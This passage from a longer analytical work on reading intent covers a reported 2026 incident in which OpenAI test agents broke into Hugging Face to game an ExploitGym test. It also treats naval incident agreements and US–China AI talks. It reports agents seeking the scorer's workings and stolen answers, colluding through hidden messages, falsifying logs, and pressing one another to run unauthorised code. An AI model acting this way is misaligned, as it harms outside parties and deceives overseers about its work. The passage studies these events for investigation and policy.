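Testing a program that labels intent requires cases where the true intent is known. The developers of the aerial system described at the start generated their own data, so they knew the intent in each case. In military encounters, the true intent is seldom known, even afterwards. If a defender moves ships in response to a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been false, or the ships may have deterred the attack.

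In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, described experiments in which AI searched surveillance data for early signs of an adversary's activity. One of his examples was a change in the number of cars in a car park, which RYAN's officers had also looked for in London forty years earlier. Software can count cars more often and more accurately than they could, but someone still has to work out why the cars are there.

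## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: successive accounts of an AI attacker's motive

In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Hugging Face had to infer what the system was after without seeing its reasoning. Six weeks later, researchers who had read the system's written reasoning published a different explanation. The case gave investigators a rare chance to check an inference about an attacker's intent.

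### An attacker without a name

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its production servers, spread between them over a weekend, and reached internal datasets and credentials. The company first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked real attack data. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days.

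Hugging Face could now describe the attacker's actions, but it could not name the operator or the model, and it did not suggest a motive. It thought the model was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the attackers were a developer's own models, which had escaped from a test. Hugging Face had not considered this possibility, so a longer log might not have helped.

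OpenAI, the operator, did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

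The two companies therefore identified the attacker by matching their records. Researchers who apply IRL to attack logs hope to identify attackers by recognising their style or preferences, but nobody did so in this case.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) thought the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The officials in RAND's exercise on an attack of unknown origin would probably have agreed, since they wanted to treat such an attack as an act of war if they suspected China. Even if a Chinese developer had truthfully explained that its agents were trying to pass a test, it might have struggled to convince anyone.

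### Stealing the answers

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and said they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers.

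Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in a longer late-July account, whose summary Schneier reproduces. By then it had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, partly from logs the agents had left on an outside server they used as a base. It inferred that the agents had guessed Hugging Face might host the answers and had tried to steal them instead of solving the tasks.

The best evidence that the agents were after the solution was what they took. They had reached deep into the company's systems, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test. An extortionist or a spy would probably have taken more. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, a study by the security firm HiddenLayer of more than 500 files that the agents left in public places, reached the same conclusion.

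These three accounts were not independent, though. OpenAI published its explanation before Hugging Face published its own, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's account. HiddenLayer wrote its study as a companion to that account. We therefore can't tell whether Hugging Face would have found the link to the test from its own logs.

### They already had the answers

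On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published their own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to leave messages for one another. The investigators also had more than 70,000 of those messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

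The messages showed that by 9 July the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They therefore had little need to steal flags when the main attack began on 11 July, a day after they first found working Hugging Face credentials.

The agents doubted, however, that their flags would count. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. Using that weakness seemed impossible for many tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents therefore looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find its code or records of earlier attempts.

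OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* calls the effort futile.

Information about the scorer was worth nothing under the real scoring rules, so an outside analyst who knew those rules and assumed that the agents did too would have rejected the right explanation. To infer the motive correctly, the analyst also had to know about the agents' false belief.

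The five datasets could not show whether the agents were looking for solutions or for clues about how the scorer judged them, because a record of an earlier attempt may contain both. The answer changed because of evidence that the agents already had the flags. A single dated message could have supplied much of that evidence without anyone reading a chain of thought, but the messages were on OpenAI's systems, where Hugging Face could not see them.

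### Seven hundred agents, several motives

METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer: its code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
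| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The July explanation therefore had some support but was incomplete. The analysis program labelled each agent with one main reason, which was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these labels in detail and says that the two reasons were often hard to separate. If 15 of the 60 belonged in the other group, the two groups would be about the same size.

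The sample also covers only agents that joined after others had found a way in, and the agents that started the search may have had different reasons. METR traces that search to an agent that noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a related test and thought it might be useful. An agent that later coordinated much of the attack hoped to find hidden logs of earlier attempts, and reasoned that even failed ones might contain new ideas. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them.

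Some agents were also following other agents' instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. An analyst who knew only the first agent's task would have missed the reason for what it did next.

The difference between the two main motives matters to a defender. An intruder looking for answers may leave once it has the right files, but one trying to learn how a scorer works has reason to keep searching source code and internal systems, especially if it thinks, as some of these agents did, that part of the scorer may be running there.

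### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, repeats the July explanation. It says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal those solutions. It separately mentions that agents tried to deceive the scorer, but does not give this as the reason for the attack.

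OpenAI's blog post of that day is closer to METR's account. It calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but adds that most agents already had the flag and that agents often kept working on Hugging Face because they were worried about the scorer. Both explanations could be right if agents began by looking for solutions and carried on because of the scorer. All the accounts agree that the agents ultimately wanted to pass the test. But the technical report doesn't explain why agents would work so hard to steal answers they could generate, so METR's explanation of the attack itself is better supported.

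Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the agents' prompt. METR says the agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. The exact wording might show how much of the agents' fear of a check came from OpenAI and how much from the paper.

### Can the reasoning be trusted?

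As in the simulated crises, a model's written reasoning may not drive its actions, but here the agents' behaviour supports what they wrote. Before the attack, they spent much of their shared effort on ways to fool the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn more about it for the others. An agent that wanted only to solve its own task would have had no reason to take that risk.

The agents also wrote down things they would probably have left out if they had meant the record to deceive people. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR searched for agents manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. In a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that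 the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The record of their actions is less reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, agents falsified the logged results of some commands. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were preparing to fool the scorer, but false entries could also have misled a human investigator reading the same log. The tampering still supports METR's account of the motive, because agents that expected nobody to check their methods would have had little reason to tamper with the log.

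A bigger weakness is that people read only a small part of the evidence. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). They delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One did not make clear that an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

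OpenAI agrees in its blog post that most of the agents already had the flags. The 60–30 split between motives deserves much less confidence than the date on which the agents obtained the flags, because only the split depends on fine judgements about their reasoning.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, although its agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems after that date. The investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

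Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can edit it and decide whether to invite its authors back. One wanted a neutral body with the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have. METR's report had already disclosed some of the facts behind these objections. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied computing worth about $400,000. METR also says that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

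To OpenAI's credit, it invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data. The early set of transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the messages about the attack, while the final set covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. The terms also don't seem to have biased the finding about motive towards OpenAI. The finding contradicts what OpenAI said in July, and a large effort to deceive a scorer is hardly more flattering to the company than stealing answers.

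More seriously, METR could not run experiments, because it could not use the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. With access, an investigator could have repeated the test in a sealed environment and told half the agents that only the flag counted. If those agents had submitted their flags and stopped, METR's explanation would have been much stronger.

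After the incident, OpenAI found that giving agents the instructions and software setup of its commercial product could reduce their tendency to attack computer systems outside the task by more than a factor of 100. This result does not show why the agents in July chose Hugging Face.

### When people set the goal

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but people set the goal, chose the targets and made the main decisions.

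In that case, the model's reasoning would have been a poor guide to the motive, because the operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. An investigator who relied on that reasoning could have concluded that the work was harmless. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the people in charge of the agents only wanted to measure their models' abilities, and the agents' reasoning showed how the test had become an attack. To the victim, both intrusions could look like thousands of rapid automated actions, so a defender also has to find out who set the goal.

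Anthropic made the attribution in 2025 because it provided the model and could see how the operators' accounts used it. In 2026, OpenAI held the messages and reasoning. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face first thought possible, no outside provider has such records, and the defender may have only its own logs.

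## Agreements and signals meant to make intentions readable

OpenAI could explain the Hugging Face attack because it held the agents' messages. A rival navy will rarely share its logs, but it may agree in advance on how its vessels will behave and how to explain an incident. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes them as voluntary, non-binding ways for rivals to communicate and become less opaque to each other.

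### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, US and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening movements, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed an agreement in May 1972. William Smith notes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiations took only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs treated them as a practical matter and kept them away from political attention.

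Under the agreement, ships had to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, and keep a safe distance when watching the other navy. Crews could no longer practise attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. They had to use agreed signals to show what they were doing and what they intended to do. Both sides had to warn mariners some days before dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

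These rules changed what a captain could infer from the other side's behaviour. Suppose 1 per cent of encounters are attacks, and an attacker always aims its guns first. If crews also aim their guns in one in ten harmless encounters, aimed guns mean a 9 per cent chance of attack. If a ban cuts that to one in 200, false alarms fall from 990 to about 50 per 10,000 encounters. But aimed guns then mean a 67 per cent chance of attack, so a crew that breaks the rule by mistake is in more danger than before.

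The evidence that encounters became safer is mostly testimony. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, refers more cautiously to the agreement's "perceived success". The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* reports that twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with the Soviet Union. Other navies evidently thought them worth having. But relations between the superpowers were also improving in the early 1970s, which may account for some of the change.

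Later agreements have had mixed results. CNAS points out that the United States and China signed maritime agreements in 1998 and 2014, yet their ships and aircraft kept having incidents. China and India had agreed on rules for their disputed border and still fought there in 2020, but both sides mostly avoided using firearms, which probably saved lives. Rules seem to help most when both sides want to avoid an incident, and less when one side is using close encounters to press a claim.

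The 1972 agreement also applied only on the high seas. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two US warships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. Each side knew what the other was doing, but they disagreed about whether it was legal. The patrol boat's boundary line could cause the same kind of dispute. The US–Soviet *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), signed in 1989, also covered forces that entered the other side's territory by accident, as a boat with a faulty position sensor might.

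### Rules for vessels without crews

*The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) argued that similar measures could reduce the risks of military AI. The CNAS report, which followed in January 2021, described several, including an "international autonomous incidents agreement" with common rules for how autonomous vehicles behave near other forces. Such an agreement is attractive mainly because outsiders can check a vehicle's behaviour without seeing its code. If the rule is to stay at least 500 metres from crewed ships, anyone with radar can tell whether a boat has broken it.

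Negotiators would have to be more precise than they were in 1972. An officer can decide what a "safe distance" is in fog or a crowded strait, but a programmer has to give the boat a number, or at least a way to calculate one. The agreement would also have to specify what a boat does when two rules conflict.

CNAS suggests that a country could also act alone by declaring that its vessels will fire only if fired on first. If every country did this and kept its word, no vessel would start a fight. However, a boat's sensors might register a flare as gunfire, and a country that expected to win by striking first would be tempted to break the rule. Submarines created a similar problem in the First World War. They could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and the rules collapsed.

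Another proposal is for vehicles to show how autonomous they are, using paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. An observer who knew that a human was steering the patrol boat remotely would at least know there was a person to contact. But a light that means "autonomous" is only a claim, unlike the real missiles a fighter pilot shows by tipping a wing. Levels of autonomy are also hard to define, and operators have misunderstood their own systems, as the Patriot officer seems to have done in 2003. CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

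Countries could also give notice before sending autonomous systems into disputed areas, or agree to keep them out. A ban would be hardest to agree on in the areas that most need one, because a government might fear that keeping its autonomous boats out of disputed water would weaken its claim to it. Notice is easier to give, and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, shows why it would be useful, since a military exercise can look like preparation for war. But an attacker can also announce an exercise, so observers still have to check that the forces do what the notice described.

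| Measure | Stage by late 2026 | Error it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents agreement for autonomous systems | Researchers' proposal | Treating an accident as deliberate |
| Markings or broadcasts | Researchers' proposal | Wrong actor; wrong idea of who was in control |
| Advance notice | Established for some naval exercises, proposed for autonomous deployments | Wrong motive, if the notice is honest |
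| Hotline for AI incidents | Agreed by the United States and China, with its use still unclear | Wrong actor; treating an accident as deliberate |
| Areas closed to autonomous weapons | Researchers' proposal | None directly, but fewer accidents to misread |

### Signals that a liar would not send

Most of these measures depend on honesty, because a hostile owner can switch on a light or send a notice as easily as a harmless owner can. A costly signal is an act that is worth taking only for a sincere party.

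Suppose the neighbour's trust is worth 5 points to the patrol boat's owner, whatever the owner wants. The owner can earn it by fitting smaller fuel tanks, so that its boats cannot operate beyond the line. An owner that only wants to be safe loses 1 point from shorter patrols, for a net gain of 4. An owner that wants to control the water beyond the line loses 8 points because it gives up that objective, for a net loss of 3. Only the owner with limited aims would fit the smaller tanks, so the neighbour can infer the owner's aims from them. A small tank is not normally evidence of restraint, but it is here because the owner chose it to prove its restraint.

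The owner could instead announce that its software forbids crossing the line. An ambitious owner would also lose 8 points by obeying that rule, but it could secretly remove the rule overnight. Either kind of owner therefore loses nothing by making the announcement, and the neighbour should not change its estimate. RAND's wargame players used autonomy settings to show resolve, and those signals had the same weakness. In Payne's simulated crises, Claude often went further than it had signalled. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observes that lying is easier when a technology offers little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

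Inspection could supply that evidence, but an inspector who read the code might also learn when the boat fires, what its sensors miss and how to defeat it. The inspection would also cover only the software version installed that day. Visible hardware is therefore a better signal than software. Showing that a boat has no gun mount reveals few secrets, and refitting a fleet takes time, during which a watchful neighbour could respond. However, even a sincere owner may need those guns against somebody else.

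### Should a navy publish when it will fire?

Publishing a navy's rules of engagement helps careful captains avoid being fired on by mistake, but it also shows opponents exactly what they can do without being fired on. Which effect matters more depends on how much the approaching vessel has to lose.

Suppose the patrol boat fires at anything that comes too close. Its owner can either publish the distance, which is 300 metres, or keep it secret, so that outsiders know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 500 metres. An opponent that wants a close look at the boat gains 1 point for every 100 metres it advances between 1,000 and 100 metres from the boat. If fired on, a crewed warship loses 10 points and a cheap drone boat loses 3.

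| Approaching vessel | Published distance | Secret distance |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed warship | Stops just outside 300 metres | Stops at 500 metres |
| Drone boat | Stops just outside 300 metres | Comes in to 100 metres and draws fire |
| Fishing boat that has to pass at 400 metres | No risk | 25 per cent risk of being fired on, as far as its captain can tell |

When the distance is secret, each 100 metres inside 500 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of being fired on. For every 100 metres, the warship loses 2.5 points on average and gains 1, so it comes no closer than 500 metres. The drone boat loses 0.75 points on average for the same gain, so it continues to approach.

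Keeping the firing distance secret is effective against a crewed warship, at some risk to fishing boats, but it makes a shot at a drone boat more likely. The drone's owner may also learn the distance by losing one boat, while others remain uncertain of it. As navies use more uncrewed vessels, the case for secrecy probably becomes weaker, at least for simple rules about distance. It remains stronger for rules that an opponent could exploit without coming close, such as which radar signals the boat treats as an attack.

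A navy can also publish part of the rule. In this example, it could promise not to fire at anything beyond 500 metres and say nothing about what happens closer in. A captain who was free to choose a route could then avoid all risk, and the warship would still stay out. In May 2020, the US Navy warned ships in the Gulf region that it might treat armed vessels within 100 metres of its warships as a threat. The warning gave careful captains a distance to keep, but it did not promise safety beyond 100 metres or commit the navy to firing at closer range.

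### Human control and the US–China talks

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). National security adviser Jake Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

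The statement mainly addresses who has the authority to order a nuclear launch. If both governments keep to it, any launch will have been ordered by a person. But it is a weak signal of either side's aims, because both probably wanted human control anyway. A person who controls the decision can still act on a machine's false warning, as Petrov's superiors might have done. CNAS also warns that a state without automatic retaliation might feel more pressure to launch early if it feared losing its leaders in a first strike.

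In September 2026, US and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with nuclear command networks or launched a military cyber operation, either government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Lonergan notes that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear which incidents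 would justify using the channel.

A hotline could help establish who acted and whether they meant to, but only once the system's owner knows. OpenAI did not start investigating its own agents until eight days after their main attack on Hugging Face began. A government in that position might sincerely deny an attack by its own system. The owner must also be willing to admit a mistake, and none of the models in Payne's crises admitted one.

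Even a truthful admission may not be convincing, because an attacker could also claim a malfunction. The owner could support its claim by taking every boat that runs the same software out of service. An owner whose software had failed would want to do this anyway, while one planning further attacks would lose the use of its boats.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods might reduce accidents, but they would not reveal what orders a government had given its boats.

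Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes their agreement in two ways: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The difference matters for the patrol boat, since a single shot from its gun is a military decision but perhaps not a major action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), and that plan could supply some of the missing detail.

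Suppose the agreement did cover every shot, and both sides trusted it. If the patrol boat then fired, the neighbour would know that a person had been involved, but not whether that person wanted a fight or believed a false alarm. The boat's owner would also find it harder to blame a malfunction, which Leys had suggested as a way for both governments to back down.
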